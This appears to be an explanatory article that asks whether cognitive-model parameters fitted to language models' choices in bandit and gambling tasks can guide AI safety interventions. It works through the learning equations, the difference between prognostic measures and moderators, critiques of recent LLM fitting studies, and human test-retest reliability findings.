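# Can Fitted Behavioral Phenotypes Guide Safety Interventions on AI Systems?

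## What a fitted behavioral phenotype is and what it is asked to do

Computational psychiatry uses mathematical models of learning and decision-making to study mental illness. It assumes that some symptoms come from measurable differences in how people learn from outcomes and choose between options. A volunteer plays a simple game for points or money, and the researcher then finds the model settings (parameters) that best reproduce the volunteer's choices. These fitted values are the volunteer's behavioral phenotype. *Dynamic computational phenotyping of human cognition* calls the same thing a "computational phenotype" and requires that each parameter have an interpretation as part of a mechanism, which excludes a bare score such as the number of points won.

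Researchers now fit the same models to large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, and some suggest that the resulting profiles could guide fine-tuning or other safety measures. This extends a hope that psychiatrists have held for more than a decade. In *Computational Psychiatry*, Adams, Huys and Roiser (2015) wrote that the field may improve how mental illness is classified, diagnosed and treated. Psychiatrists currently diagnose from symptoms, and one diagnosis can cover people whose problems have different causes. Many patients do not benefit from the available treatments, and in *The promise of a model-based psychiatry*, Hauser, Skvortsova and colleagues (2022) describe the search for an effective treatment as slow trial and error.

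Suppose two patients diagnosed with depression both score low in a reward game. One barely revises an estimate after a win, while the other revises normally but then picks almost at random. They have the same diagnosis and the same score, and only the fitted parameters distinguish them. If the two faults respond to different treatments, a clinician who knows the parameters can choose a better treatment than one who knows only the diagnosis. Testing whether the faults respond differently requires comparing treatments, since game data alone are not enough. *Predictive coding in psychopathology* still describes treatment selection from such estimates as a major goal rather than an established practice.

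### The learning model

Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, explain the basic model with two slot machines. One pays out on 20% of plays and the other on 80%, and the player starts without knowing which is which. The player holds an estimated value $V$ for each machine, and each outcome moves the estimate for the machine just played:

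$$V_{\text{new}} = V + \alpha\,(r - V)$$

Here $r$ is the reward (1 for a payout, 0 for nothing) and $\alpha$ is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. The term in brackets is the prediction error, the gap between the outcome and the player's estimate. In an example from *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond*, someone who expects £10 and receives £16 has a prediction error of £6, and with a learning rate of 0.5 their next expectation is £13. Psychologists call this equation the Rescorla–Wagner rule.

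The learning rate $\alpha$ controls how much each past outcome counts toward the current estimate. When the rule is applied repeatedly, an outcome from $k$ plays before the latest one has weight $\alpha(1-\alpha)^k$. At $\alpha = 0.3$, the last three outcomes have weights of 0.30, 0.21 and 0.15, latest first, so the estimate behaves like a running average over many plays. At $\alpha = 0.9$, the weights are 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, so the estimate is little more than the latest outcome.

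The second half of the model turns values into choices. The softmax rule gives the probability of choosing machine A over machine B:

$$P(A) = \frac{e^{\beta V_A}}{e^{\beta V_A} + e^{\beta V_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (V_A - V_B)}}$$

The parameter $\beta$ is the inverse temperature. At $\beta = 0$ the player picks at random, and when $\beta$ is large the player picks the higher-valued machine almost every time. The probability of each choice depends only on $\beta$ times the gap between the two values, so the size of a fitted $\beta$ depends on the units of reward. If the researcher codes a payout as 100 instead of 1, the same choices yield a $\beta$ one hundred times smaller.

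A player with $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\beta = 3$ starts with both values at zero, so the first choice is equally likely to be A or B. The player picks A and gets a reward of 1, so the prediction error is 1 − 0 = 1 and $V_A$ becomes 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, while $V_B$ stays at 0. The gap between the values multiplied by $\beta$ is 0.9, so the probability of choosing A on the next play is $1/(1+e^{-0.9})$, or about 0.71. With $\beta = 10$ it would be 0.95. If the player picks A again and gets nothing, $V_A$ drops to 0.3 + 0.3 × (0 − 0.3) = 0.21, and the probability of choosing A a third time falls to 0.65.

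Fitting reverses this calculation, using the choices and outcomes to estimate $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Suppose the player chose A and got a payout, chose A again and got nothing, then chose B. With $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\beta = 3$, the model gives those three choices probabilities of 0.50, 0.71 and 0.35, which multiply to 0.12. With $\alpha = 0.9$ and the same $\beta$, $V_A$ rises to 0.9 and then falls to 0.09, the probabilities are 0.50, 0.94 and 0.43, and the product is 0.20. The faster learning rate therefore fits this player's choices better so far. In the simplest method, a computer repeats the comparison over many pairs of values and keeps the pair with the highest product. Three choices provide very little evidence about the right values; the example that Wilson and Collins use has 1,000 plays.

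For both parameters, whether a value is a fault depends on the environment. A slow learner does well on machines with fixed odds, because one unlucky play barely changes the estimate, but does badly if the odds swap halfway through.

Both names can also confuse readers when the player is a language model. This learning rate is unrelated to the step size of the same name in neural-network training, because the network's weights stay fixed during the game and the record of past plays is in the prompt. The inverse temperature is estimated from the system's choices, unlike the sampling temperature, which a developer sets.

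### Five claims, five kinds of study

Researchers who call a fitted parameter useful can mean any of five things.

- The parameter differs between groups. Patients with some diagnosis have lower learning rates, on average, than people without it. One session per person is enough to show this.
- The parameter changes as people improve. This takes at least two sessions per person and a comparison group, since people who replay a game may change through practice alone.
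- The parameter forecasts the outcome whatever treatment a person gets, which makes it a prognostic measure. The researcher measures first, then waits to see how people fare.
- The parameter forecasts which of two treatments will work better for a given person, which makes it a moderator. The study has to include both treatments, preferably with random assignment.
- Using the parameter improves results. Here the researcher randomizes the way of deciding: some clinicians choose treatments with the profile in hand and others without it.

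Hauser and colleagues note that psychiatric researchers mostly use mechanism-based models to compare groups, and that clinicians do not yet use them to predict diagnoses or outcomes. A difference between group averages is a weak basis for a decision about one person, because the groups can still overlap heavily. Fewer studies have tested whether fitted parameters predict treatment outcomes.

All five claims also depend on the measurement itself. In *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters*, Pike, Board and colleagues (2026) list four assumptions, often left implicit, behind the promise of the field: that fitting can recover the true parameter values, that the values stay stable over time, that parameters with the same name reflect similar processes in different tasks, and that the parameters relate to symptoms. A parameter that drifts from week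 to week for no known reason will predict poorly, and the drift will hide the effect of any treatment that changes the parameter.

### Prognostic measure or moderator

Cancer medicine has had to distinguish prognostic measures, which predict how a patient will fare, from moderators, which predict how much a particular treatment will help. A large tumor or cancer in the nearby lymph nodes is prognostic because it means a worse outlook for the patient. In breast cancer, the estrogen receptor is a moderator of the effect of tamoxifen, a drug that works by blocking that receptor. In the trial results reported in *Status of adjuvant endocrine therapy for breast cancer*, tamoxifen cut recurrence by roughly 40% in patients whose tumors had the receptor and gave no benefit in those whose tumors lacked it (a relative risk of 0.97).

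"Predictive" in drug regulation means close to the opposite of "predictor" as psychiatrists often use it. Drug regulators call a moderator a "predictive biomarker", although a prognostic measure also predicts something. Psychiatrists often follow the methodologist Kraemer's definitions, which *A systematic review of predictors and moderators of treatment response* quotes. In these definitions, a "predictor" has a main effect on the outcome and no interaction with treatment, while moderators "specify for whom and under what conditions treatment works".

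In symbols, let $M$ be 1 if a person has the marker and 0 if not, and let $T$ be 1 for a new treatment and 0 for the standard one. The expected outcome is

$$E[Y] = b_0 + b_1 M + b_2 T + b_3 M T$$

The prognostic information is in the coefficient $b_1$. The gain from switching a person to the new treatment is $b_2 + b_3 M$, so $b_1$ does not affect the choice between treatments. If $b_3$ is zero, everyone gains the same amount and the marker cannot help anyone choose.

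A study of one treatment cannot estimate $b_3$. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Understanding Prognostic versus Predictive Biomarkers* illustrates this with pairs of survival curves. The invented percentages below follow the same pattern.

| Marker | Patient | Well after standard treatment | Well after new treatment | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prognostic only | has marker | 60% | 80% | 20 points |
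| Prognostic only | lacks marker | 30% | 50% | 20 points |
| Prognostic and moderator | has marker | 30% | 70% | 40 points |
| Prognostic and moderator | lacks marker | 70% | 70% | none |

A researcher who gave everyone the new treatment would see only the 80% against 50% for one marker and the 70% against 70% for the other. The first would seem useful for choosing a treatment and the second useless, when the reverse is true. The same error is easy to make with AI systems. A developer who fine-tunes twenty models and finds that a fitted parameter forecasts which ones behave well afterwards does not yet know whether those models needed fine-tuning rather than, say, a different prompt.

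Even a real moderator may leave the decision unchanged. Antibiotics for a sore throat work better when a swab finds streptococcus. *Treatment of acute pharyngitis in children* reports that doctors have to treat 6 patients with a positive swab, or 21 with a negative one, for one extra patient to be free of symptoms on day three. The drug helps in both groups, so whether to withhold it after a negative swab also depends on side effects and other drawbacks. Moderators are most useful when the better treatment differs between the groups, which in the equation means that $b_2$ and $b_2 + b_3$ have opposite signs.

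A purely prognostic measure can still justify action. Cuzick (2018), in *Prognosis vs Treatment Interaction*, argues that for nontargeted treatments prognosis often matters more than interaction. A treatment that cuts everyone's risk by a quarter lowers a 40% risk by ten percentage points and an 8% risk by two. The patient at higher risk might reasonably accept side effects that the other should refuse. (Treatment and baseline risk do interact on this absolute scale, so claims about moderators need to state their scale.) Similarly, an AI developer could use a profile that forecast harmful behavior to decide how much to spend on safeguards for a given system, but would need a moderator to decide which safeguards to use.

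### From patients to computers

*Computational Psychiatry for Computers* (Schulz and Dayan, 2020) proposes applying the methods of computational psychiatry to machines. Schulz and Dayan argue that choosing well over the long run, in a world that is changing and only partly visible, takes more computation than any real system has. People therefore use shortcuts, and every shortcut fails in some situations. Because these failures come from the difficulty of the decision problem rather than from biology, Schulz and Dayan expect artificial systems in the same environments to fail in some of the same ways.

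Schulz and Dayan sort AI systems' failures by where they arise. A system may be solving the wrong problem, as in the thought experiment where an AI turns the planet into paperclip factories because its makers told it to maximize paperclips. It may have adapted to the wrong environment. In a well-known story, which Schulz and Dayan flag as possibly apocryphal, a neural network trained to spot camouflaged tanks learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones because the tank photographs were all taken on cloudy days. Or a system may reach a wrong solution to the right problem, as when a program that learns only from past rewards keeps repeating an action after it has stopped producing them. Schulz and Dayan also imagine a computer edition of the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, the standard handbook of psychiatric diagnosis.

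They are more tentative about treatment. They say rewriting the millions of weights in a neural network by hand would be "a fool's errand", so they look for something closer to therapy. One option is to change the system's experience, for instance to undo a bias it picked up from its data. Another is to reset "by fiat" the parameters of its shortcuts, such as its assumption about how quickly the environment changes, which governs how fast it adapts.

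That second option is the closest the paper comes to an intervention guided by a phenotype. It assumes that the parameter exists in the machine as something an engineer can set, which is true of a reinforcement-learning program with a learning rate written into its code. This may not be true of a language model, because the learning rate fitted to its choices summarizes those choices and may not correspond to any single quantity inside the network.

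Schulz and Dayan fitted no model to any system's behavior, tested no treatment, and did not claim that a measured parameter would show which remedy a given system needs. They warned that computational psychiatry was in its earliest days and that its future usefulness was uncertain. They set emotions and feelings aside to concentrate on bad decisions, so their proposal does not depend on computers suffering.

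CogBench later measured language models' behavior with a battery of psychology experiments. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, fitted the value update and softmax rule to the choices of three commercial models. *Emergence of psychopathological computations in large language models* (2025) instead looked for the structure of mental disorders in language models' internal processing, explicitly without assuming subjective experience.

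### What a profile would have to choose between

A developer worried about how an AI system behaves has roughly these options:

- Prompts: add instructions or examples to the text that the system reads before it answers.
- Fine-tuning: train the system further on selected examples or rewards, which changes its weights.
- Steering internal activations: alter the numbers passing between the network's layers while it runs, to push its output in a chosen direction.
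- Monitoring: have people or another program check what the system does, and block or report the bad cases.
- Restricted release: limit who can use the system, for which tasks and with which tools.

Developers use prompts, fine-tuning and steering to change the tendency itself. Monitoring and restricted release limit the damage without changing the tendency, so a developer using them may need only a good forecast from a profile.

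Choosing between the options asks for much more. Someone who wants a fitted profile to make that choice has to show, in roughly this order:

1. that the model describes the system's choices at all;
2. that a repeated measurement gives similar values, and that the parameters keep their meaning from one task to another;
3. that the values forecast something outside the game, which for patients means the outcome of treatment and for a language model means its behavior in other settings;
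4. that an intervention aimed at the measured tendency really changes it, which clinical researchers call target engagement;
5. that the profile picks out which of two interventions will work better for a given system;
6. that people who decide with the profile get better results than people who decide without it.

A forecast is enough for a developer who only needs to decide whether to hold a system back. Using the profile to choose between fine-tuning and a new prompt also requires a comparison of interventions, and so far, at least in psychiatry, most of the evidence comes from studies that did not compare interventions.

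## Fitting a cognitive model to a language model's choices

Fitting a cognitive model always produces parameter estimates, even when the best fit matches the choices poorly. Psychologists therefore run checks before and after fitting. Researchers who study language models have adopted this procedure, but they sometimes omit steps.

### The procedure

The researcher first picks a task in which different parameter values lead to different choices. Most pick a "bandit" task, a slot-machine game like the one described earlier. *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used two. In the first, the player spent 10 rounds choosing between two machines with fixed average payouts, then started again with a new pair. In the second, the average payouts of four machines drifted over 300 rounds, so a player who never went back to a machine could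 miss its improvement. The human baseline came from earlier studies, with 45 people in the first task and 31 in the second.

Next, the researcher turns the game into text and puts the record of past plays in each prompt. The wording can affect the model's choices. Some models favor whichever option comes first, so *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) rotated the order of the options. Whether a model may reason before answering also matters. Zhang and colleagues told some models to answer with only a number and others that they could "think out loud" first.

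A program then sends the prompt, records the choice, draws a payout, adds both to the history and repeats. One complete game is called a run. Researchers collect many runs and usually treat each as a separate participant, although they all come from the same network.

With the choices in hand, the researcher compares candidate models. Zhang and colleagues built theirs up in stages. The fullest version of their softmax rule gives the probability of choosing machine $k$ as

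$$P(k) = \frac{e^{\beta\,(Q_k + \phi S_k + \rho I_k)}}{\sum_i e^{\beta\,(Q_i + \phi S_i + \rho I_i)}}$$

Here $Q_k$ is the machine's estimated value, $S_k$ is the uncertainty of that estimate, and $I_k$ is 1 if the player chose the same machine last time and 0 otherwise. A positive $\phi$ means that the player seeks out machines it knows little about, which psychologists call directed exploration. A positive $\rho$ means that the player tends to repeat its last choice out of habit, regardless of the reward. The simplest candidate drops both the exploration and habit terms, and the middle one drops only the habit term. A fourth candidate uses a related formula in which choices become more consistent as uncertainty falls.

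They scored each candidate by how well it predicted runs not used in the fit. For OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini in the two-machine game, the four candidates were nearly tied. For o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, at its high reasoning setting, the simplest candidate gave the actual choices an average probability of about 0.70, and the fourth about 0.84 (converted from the log scores in the paper). No candidate was best for every language model, so a comparison that uses one equation for all the models will describe some better than others.

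The model can be fitted to each run separately or to all runs together. *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* (Zhu, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) formulates the separate fit as an optimization problem and shows why it is difficult. The inverse temperature multiplies the weight of each past outcome, so a learning rate of 0.1 with an inverse temperature of 10 gives the latest payout the same influence on the next choice as 0.2 with 5. The two pairs can be told apart only by how quickly the payout's influence fades, and a short run contains little evidence about that. The problem is also non-convex, so a simple search can stop at a pair of values that fits better than nearby pairs but is not the best overall.

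In a hierarchical fit, the researcher assumes that the runs of one language model have parameters scattered around a common average, and estimates the average and the individual values together. Estimates for runs with little evidence move toward the average. This makes the estimates more stable, but it also makes the runs look more alike than separate fits would.

To test parameter recovery, Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 players in the four-machine game with a known average inverse temperature (0.168), uncertainty bonus (0.879) and habit bonus (5.45). Refitting the model gave 0.171, 0.872 and 5.41. Recovery was good, but they took the true values from their human data. The uncertainty bonuses they later fitted to language models in this game ran from about −2.5 to −10.5, far outside the range they had checked.

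The last check is to have the fitted model play the game and compare its choices with the language model's. The best candidate can still fail this check, because it was only compared with the other equations tried. One simple test is to compare how often the two models switch machines after a loss.

### Two planets, three language models

*Rigidity in LLM Bandits* (Wang and colleagues, March 2026) shows why this last check matters. The study tested DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5. The prompt told each model that it was a space explorer choosing between Planet X and Planet Y in search of gold coins. The model could reply with only one token (a word or piece of a word), and the program counted anything other than X or Y as a failure.

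In one condition both planets gave a reward 25% of the time, and in the other X gave one 75% of the time and Y 25%. Wang and colleagues tested each condition under four decoding settings, which control how the system picks each token from the network's probabilities. The settings ran from strict (temperature 0, which always picks the most probable token) to exploratory (temperature 2, which makes unlikely tokens much more common). Each model played 200 runs of 100 trials per condition.

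When the planets were equally good, the models still settled on one of them. Under strict decoding, between 90% and 97% of runs had at least four-fifths of their choices on a single planet. The models almost always started with X. After a loss, DeepSeek and Gemini-2.5 switched 3% of the time and GPT-4.1 switched 9% of the time. People playing a comparable game split their choices evenly on average. Settling on one planet didn't reduce the models' rewards when the planets were equally good, and it helped when X was better, since under strict decoding they chose X at least 95% of the time.

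Wang and colleagues then fitted the value update and softmax rule hierarchically. They capped the inverse temperature at 5 to keep it interpretable.

| Condition | Learning rate (group average) | Inverse temperature (group average) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal planets | 0.09 to 0.22 | 4.9984 to 4.9991 |
| X better | 0.17 to 0.33 | about 4.99, except Gemini-2.5 at temperature 2 (0.93) |

They interpret this as slow learning combined with nearly deterministic choice. An early lucky win slightly raises the value of one option, the model then chooses that option almost every time, and later evidence changes the values too slowly to reverse the preference. Changing the decoding settings mostly left the pattern intact.

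They also computed an intraclass correlation for each parameter, a reliability score that is near 1 when repeated measurements preserve the differences between cases and near 0 when they do not. The learning rate scored high for every model in both conditions. The inverse temperature scored about 0 with equal planets, and with unequal planets its score depended on the model and the decoding setting. Wang and colleagues attribute the zero to the ceiling, because when every run has a value of almost exactly 5, there are no differences to preserve. That is plausible, but it means that runs did not differ measurably in inverse temperature, on which half of their explanation depends. Wang and colleagues also do not say which measurements they used as the test and which as the retest, so the high score for the learning rate is hard to interpret.

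### Do the fitted values reproduce the choices?

Suppose a model has settled on X in the equal condition. X pays out a quarter of the time, so with payouts coded as 1 and failures as 0 its estimated value hovers around 0.25. If Y has never paid, its value is 0. With an inverse temperature of 5, the probability of switching is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{5 \times 0.25}} \approx 0.22$$

The real models switched after 3% to 9% of losses, so the fitted player switches far too often. The 22% figure even underestimates its switching after a loss, because the loss has just lowered the value of X and any past payout from Y would narrow the gap further. The mismatch is even clearer over whole runs, since roughly two-thirds of the DeepSeek and Gemini-2.5 runs had no switches after a warm-up period. A player that switches 22% of the time would have about a four-in-a-million chance of getting through even 50 plays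 without switching.

This calculation assumes that the fit coded rewards as 0 and 1, which is very probably right. If the fit had used the 100 coins mentioned in the prompt, an inverse temperature of 5 would make switching practically impossible, and the few switches that did occur would have lowered the estimate to about 0.1, far below the cap. The paper's reward totals, about 25 per 100 trials with equal planets, also count each payout as 1.

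The cap of 5 on the inverse temperature is one likely cause of the mismatch. With a value gap of 0.25, 3% switching requires an inverse temperature of about 14, and 9% requires about 9, so the fit stopped just below the cap. The prior (the starting assumption about likely values) was centered on 2.5 and put averages this close to 5 about 3.4 standard deviations out, which suggests that the data strongly favored values above the cap. The cap matters less with unequal planets, where a value gap of 0.75 and an inverse temperature of 5 predict about 2% switching, in line with what DeepSeek and Gemini-2.5 did under strict decoding.

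A missing habit term could produce the same pattern. The models may tend to repeat their last answer, perhaps because the prompt contains a long list of lines in which they chose X. The fitted equation has no habit term, so it can account for this repetition only through a higher inverse temperature. A 3% switching rate corresponds to log-odds of about 3.5 in favor of the current planet. An inverse temperature of 14 with no habit would produce that value, as would an inverse temperature of 5 with a habit term of 2.2, or a habit term of 3.5 with no value learning.

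When both options start with a value of zero, the equation predicts an even split on the first trial, whatever the inverse temperature. But the models almost always chose X, so at least part of their behavior was a preference for a label or a position, which the equation leaves out.

Wang and colleagues rejected the cap as an explanation, writing in their results that the ceiling "reflects genuine over-determinism in policy rather than a boundary-induced distortion". They are more cautious at the end of the paper, where they suggest that cognitive models with a habit term or a channel for formatting errors may show whether the ceiling is genuine or comes from a misspecified model. This caution seems right. The choices were repetitive, but the fit does not show that the repetition came from acting firmly on learned values.

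At temperature 0, the language model makes nearly the same choice whenever it sees the same history, so there is almost no randomness in its choices to measure. A finite fitted inverse temperature then mostly reflects how poorly the difference between two estimated values summarizes the rule the language model follows.

### The refit that would decide

Wang and colleagues put the data from every run in a public repository, so a researcher could run a better test without a new experiment. The researcher would raise the cap on the inverse temperature to about 50, add a habit term and a starting preference for one planet, and fit versions with and without each addition. They would then score the versions on held-out runs and simulate choices from the best one. If the inverse temperature rose to about 14 and the habit term did not improve the scores, the original interpretation would hold. If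 the habit term explained most of the choices and the inverse temperature fell, the language models would be repeating themselves more than following values.

Losing streaks should distinguish the two accounts best. With a value of 0.25 for X, a learning rate of 0.15 and an inverse temperature of 14, the predicted chance of switching starts at about 3%. Each loss lowers X's value, so the chance rises to about 17% after five losses in a row and 33% after ten. A pure habit would keep the chance at 3% throughout. Streaks of five losses are common with a 25% payout rate.

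The choices before the first payout offer another test. Both values are still zero, so the value-only model predicts 50% switching at any inverse temperature. Testing this prediction takes the individual trials rather than the published averages, because these early losses are only about 4% of all losses in a run.

However, a large fitted habit bonus would not be enough to show that a model has a habit. Zhang and colleagues fitted their equation to a simple algorithm that always picks the machine with the highest average so far. The algorithm has no habit, but its fitted habit bonus was 12.5, compared with about 1 for people in the researchers' ten-round game. The bonus was high because the machine with the highest average rarely changes, so the algorithm keeps repeating its choice. Anyone who adds a habit term should therefore first simulate players with and without habits and check that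 the fitted values differ between them.

### When the model changes, so does the phenotype

The same team has since reported how much an added term can change the fitted inverse temperature. *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, April 2026) tested newer models on a game in which the better option changes during play. Each model played 200 runs of 250 trials under each of two schedules, one with a fixed cycle of changes and one with random changes. For the fit, the team coded coins won as +1 and coins lost as −1. This makes the gaps between the options' values about twice as large as coding by 0 and 1 would, so a given inverse temperature implies much more consistent choices than it did in the March study.

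They fitted two equations. The first has separate learning rates for wins and losses. The second adds counterfactual updating, in which a win for one option also lowers the value of the other, as if the other had lost. The table gives the results for the random schedule. The human data come from an earlier study of a similar task.

| Player | Inverse temperature, first equation | Inverse temperature, second equation | Learning rate for wins, first equation | Learning rate for wins, second equation |
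|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.52 | 2.50 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Gemini-3 | 8.46 | 5.56 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.02 | 3.75 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| People | 1.33 | 1.30 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Only the equation differs between the columns, yet DeepSeek's inverse temperature fell by two-thirds and its learning rate for wins more than tripled. One comparison between the schedules also reversed. Under the first equation, DeepSeek learned from wins much more slowly when the changes were random (0.14 against 0.42), but under the second it learned slightly faster (0.52 against 0.47). Its learning rate for losses stayed very low, between 0.02 and 0.03. That estimate also matches the raw choices, since DeepSeek switched after fewer than 4% of losses, while people switched after about half.

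Wang and colleagues write that when a model leaves out counterfactual updating, the inverse temperature "can become a catch-all for missing structure". They add that unmodelled repetition may also make choices look deterministic, but they did not include a habit term here either. They ask readers to compare players within one equation rather than treat single values as psychological measurements. They compared the two equations with a standard score for fit and complexity and ran predictive checks on simulated choices, but the paper does not report the results of either.

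The choice of equation matters for safety work because Wang and colleagues match remedies to mechanisms. They suggest that a model that neglects losses needs prompting or training that makes it explain what each loss implies, and that a model that suppresses the alternative should evaluate the unchosen option on every trial. Both remedies are simple examples of phenotype-guided interventions, but the team tested neither. If the model were instead copying its earlier answers, a developer might do better to change how the prompt presents the history.

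### Exploration and gambling

In the two 2025 studies, which gave the language models more room to reason, the models seemed less stubborn. In the two-machine game, Zhang and colleagues found little directed exploration when the models had to answer immediately. DeepSeek-V3's uncertainty bonus was −0.22, compared with 1.08 for people. When the prompt let it write out its reasoning, the bonus rose to 2.55. Raising the reasoning setting of o3-mini increased its bonus from 1.20 to 2.56. A fitted profile therefore describes a model together with its prompt and reasoning setting, and a profile measured with reasoning off may not describe the same model deployed with reasoning on.

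In the four-machine game, every language model had a negative uncertainty bonus, while people had a positive one. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models failed to explore effectively when payouts drifted. The scores partly support this, since models that answered immediately lost about twice as much to missed payouts as people did, although several reasoning versions came close to the human level. The negative bonus is weaker evidence, because the same fit gave a bonus of about −10 to the Upper Confidence Bound algorithm, which explores uncertain options by design. Its exploration appeared as an aversion to uncertainty because the algorithm assumes that payouts stay fixed and so measures uncertainty differently from the fitted equation.

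Their results also contain a reversal like DeepSeek's. With the simplest equation in the two-machine game, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had a lower inverse temperature than people (0.24 against 0.31), which would make its choices more random. Its inverse temperature was higher than people's (0.59 against 0.44) once the equation included the uncertainty and habit terms.

Li and colleagues used the Iowa Gambling Task, which psychologists designed to study poor decisions after brain damage. The player draws from four decks. Two pay well on each draw but carry penalties large enough to make them worse over time than the other two, which pay less per draw. Five language models and 120 people each played 80 rounds, and the models had to give a reason before every choice. All five models outscored the people.

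Their learning equation looks similar to the ones above, but its "learning rate" means something close to the opposite. The expected value of deck $j$ is

$$E_j(t) = A\,E_j(t-1) + \delta_j(t)\,u(t)$$

where $u$ is the subjective value of the latest outcome and $\delta_j$ is 1 for the chosen deck and 0 for the others. Li and colleagues call $A$ the learning rate, but it is the share of the old value that survives each round. People averaged 0.71, so an outcome lost half its influence in about two rounds. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 0.98, which stretches that to about 31 rounds. The "higher learning rates" of the language models in this study thus mean slower forgetting, and they agree with the low learning rates that Wang and colleagues found in March. A reader who compared only the parameter names would think the two studies disagreed.

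Li and colleagues also report that all five language models chose more consistently than people. For Gemini, the difference appears only in the ranking of individual estimates, since its average was 0.413 and the human average was 0.414. The consistency parameter multiplies subjective values, which depend on another fitted parameter, an exponent that sets how fast value grows with the size of an outcome. A win of 100 units is worth about 4 at the average human exponent and about 80 at GPT-4o's. With the same consistency value as a person, GPT-4o would therefore choose the higher-valued option much more reliably.

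The problem with the cap also appears in the study's second task, the Cambridge Gambling Task. The player sees ten boxes, some red and some blue, and bets on which color hides a coin. The fitted equation has a "probability distortion" parameter with a maximum of 5, and the language models averaged between 4.3 and 5.0. Li and colleagues interpret this as the models overestimating the chances of likely events. But the models picked the more common color nearly every time, which is the best policy for a player who judges the odds correctly. With six red boxes and four blue, the equation predicts the better choice only 88% of the time, even with the parameter at its maximum and no color bias. The fitted values may be high because the equation has no other way to describe a player who almost always chooses correctly.

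Li and colleagues report that all their estimates converged, meaning that repeated runs of the fitting program reached the same answer. A badly specified model can also converge, so the checks on recovery and simulated choices are still necessary.

### CogBench

An earlier study, *CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024), was broader but shallower. It ran 35 language models through seven psychology experiments and derived ten behavioral measures, offered as a toolkit for "phenotyping" models. Besides bandit games, the experiments involved weighing evidence, planning over two steps, choosing between money now and money later, and pumping up a balloon that might burst. The models dated from 2023 and included GPT-4, Claude 2 and many versions of Llama 2, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

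Larger models scored better and relied more on planning, while the amount of training data made no clear difference. Models trained on human feedback, which rewards the kinds of answers that human raters prefer, behaved more like people. They were about twice as close to human behavior on a two-dimensional map of the results, but their average distance across the full set of measures was only 11.7% smaller. Most of these comparisons are between models that also differed in other ways, though the analysis grouped models that shared a common base.

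Prompting also changed the measures. Asking five models to reason step by step improved their probability estimates by 9% and increased planning by 65%. Asking them to step back and state the general principles before answering improved the estimates by only 3% but increased planning by 119%. Coda-Forno and colleagues called this part of their analysis an initial observation and suggested that such results might one day help users choose a prompting technique.

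In CogBench's balloon game, Llama-2-70 and its chat version earned the same score, but one took every risk and the other took none. This was the paper's best case for looking beyond scores. CogBench also reported high learning rates (in the usual sense of fast updating) for most models, whereas the March 2026 study found low ones. The models, games and prompts all differed, so these results can't show whether language models have changed or the parameter depends on the task. Coda-Forno and colleagues also noted that psychologists had shown that these tasks relate to people's behavior outside the laboratory, but that this was "yet to be shown" for language models.

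## Checking that the measurement is reliable and keeps its meaning

A parameter can reproduce a player's choices in one session but have a different value when it is estimated from the next session or from another game. Psychologists have studied both problems far more thoroughly in people than anyone has in language models, so the human results are the best available guide to what these games and equations can measure.

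### Five games, played twice

Pike and colleagues tested their four assumptions on 548 adults in the UK. Each person spent about 70 minutes online playing five games and answering mental health questionnaires, and 115 of them repeated everything two weeks later. In one game, players chose among four doors whose chances of a win and a loss drifted over 200 trials. In two others, they decided whether a mental task was worth the points offered and explored slot machines with fixed or variable payouts. In the last two, they chose between a sure amount and a 50/50 gamble, and judged which way a cloud of dots was moving when one answer was rewarded more often than the other. They fitted five candidate models to each game and kept the best one.

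Recovery was excellent for most parameters, with correlations above 0.75 between the true and recovered values. The clear exception was sensitivity to reward in the dot game, with a correlation of 0.46.

Test-retest reliability averaged 0.43 when the team compared each person's estimates from the two sessions. The average rose to 0.64 when they fitted both sessions in one model that also estimated the correlation between the sessions. Three of the four parameters in the dot game had a reliability of zero by either method.

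The lower average, 0.43, describes the estimate a clinician would have after one ordinary session, and it is the relevant figure for decisions about a patient based on that session alone. The joint model allows for the noise in each session, so its 0.64 is closer to how stable the people themselves were. The gap suggests that longer sessions would make the estimates more reliable.

Suppose a clinic gave one treatment to patients above the median on some parameter and another to those below it. With a reliability of 0.43 and normally distributed scores, 36% of patients would be on the other side of the median two weeks later, compared with 50% if sides were assigned by coin toss. The share would be 28% at a reliability of 0.64 and still 14% at 0.9.

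The links to symptoms were weak. People with more anxiety and low mood were slightly less sensitive to reward in the effort game (r = −0.10). People with less motivation and interest were slightly less sensitive to reward in the dot game (also −0.10), but that link disappeared when the team estimated it inside the model. The team had also predicted that depressed people would learn faster from punishment, but the correlation was 0.07 and not statistically significant. The participants were members of the public, most with mild symptoms or none, which limits how large any correlation could be. The results might differ in a sample of patients.

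### How noise shrinks a correlation

If two measures have reliabilities $R_x$ and $R_y$, and their errors are unrelated, the correlation a researcher sees is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_x R_y}$$

Say a parameter truly correlates at 0.30 with how well patients do in treatment. If the parameter has a reliability of 0.43 and the outcome questionnaire 0.80, the observed correlation is 0.30 × √(0.43 × 0.80), or about 0.18. The parameter then appears to explain 3% of the variation in outcomes instead of 9%. With these reliabilities, even a perfect correlation would be observed as only 0.59. A study needs about 85 people for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.30, and about 250 for one of 0.18.

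Noise alone doesn't account for the weak links to symptoms, though. With the same two reliabilities, an observed correlation of 0.10 implies a true one of about 0.17, which is still small. For the effort game, Pike and colleagues estimated the correlation inside the model at 0.11.

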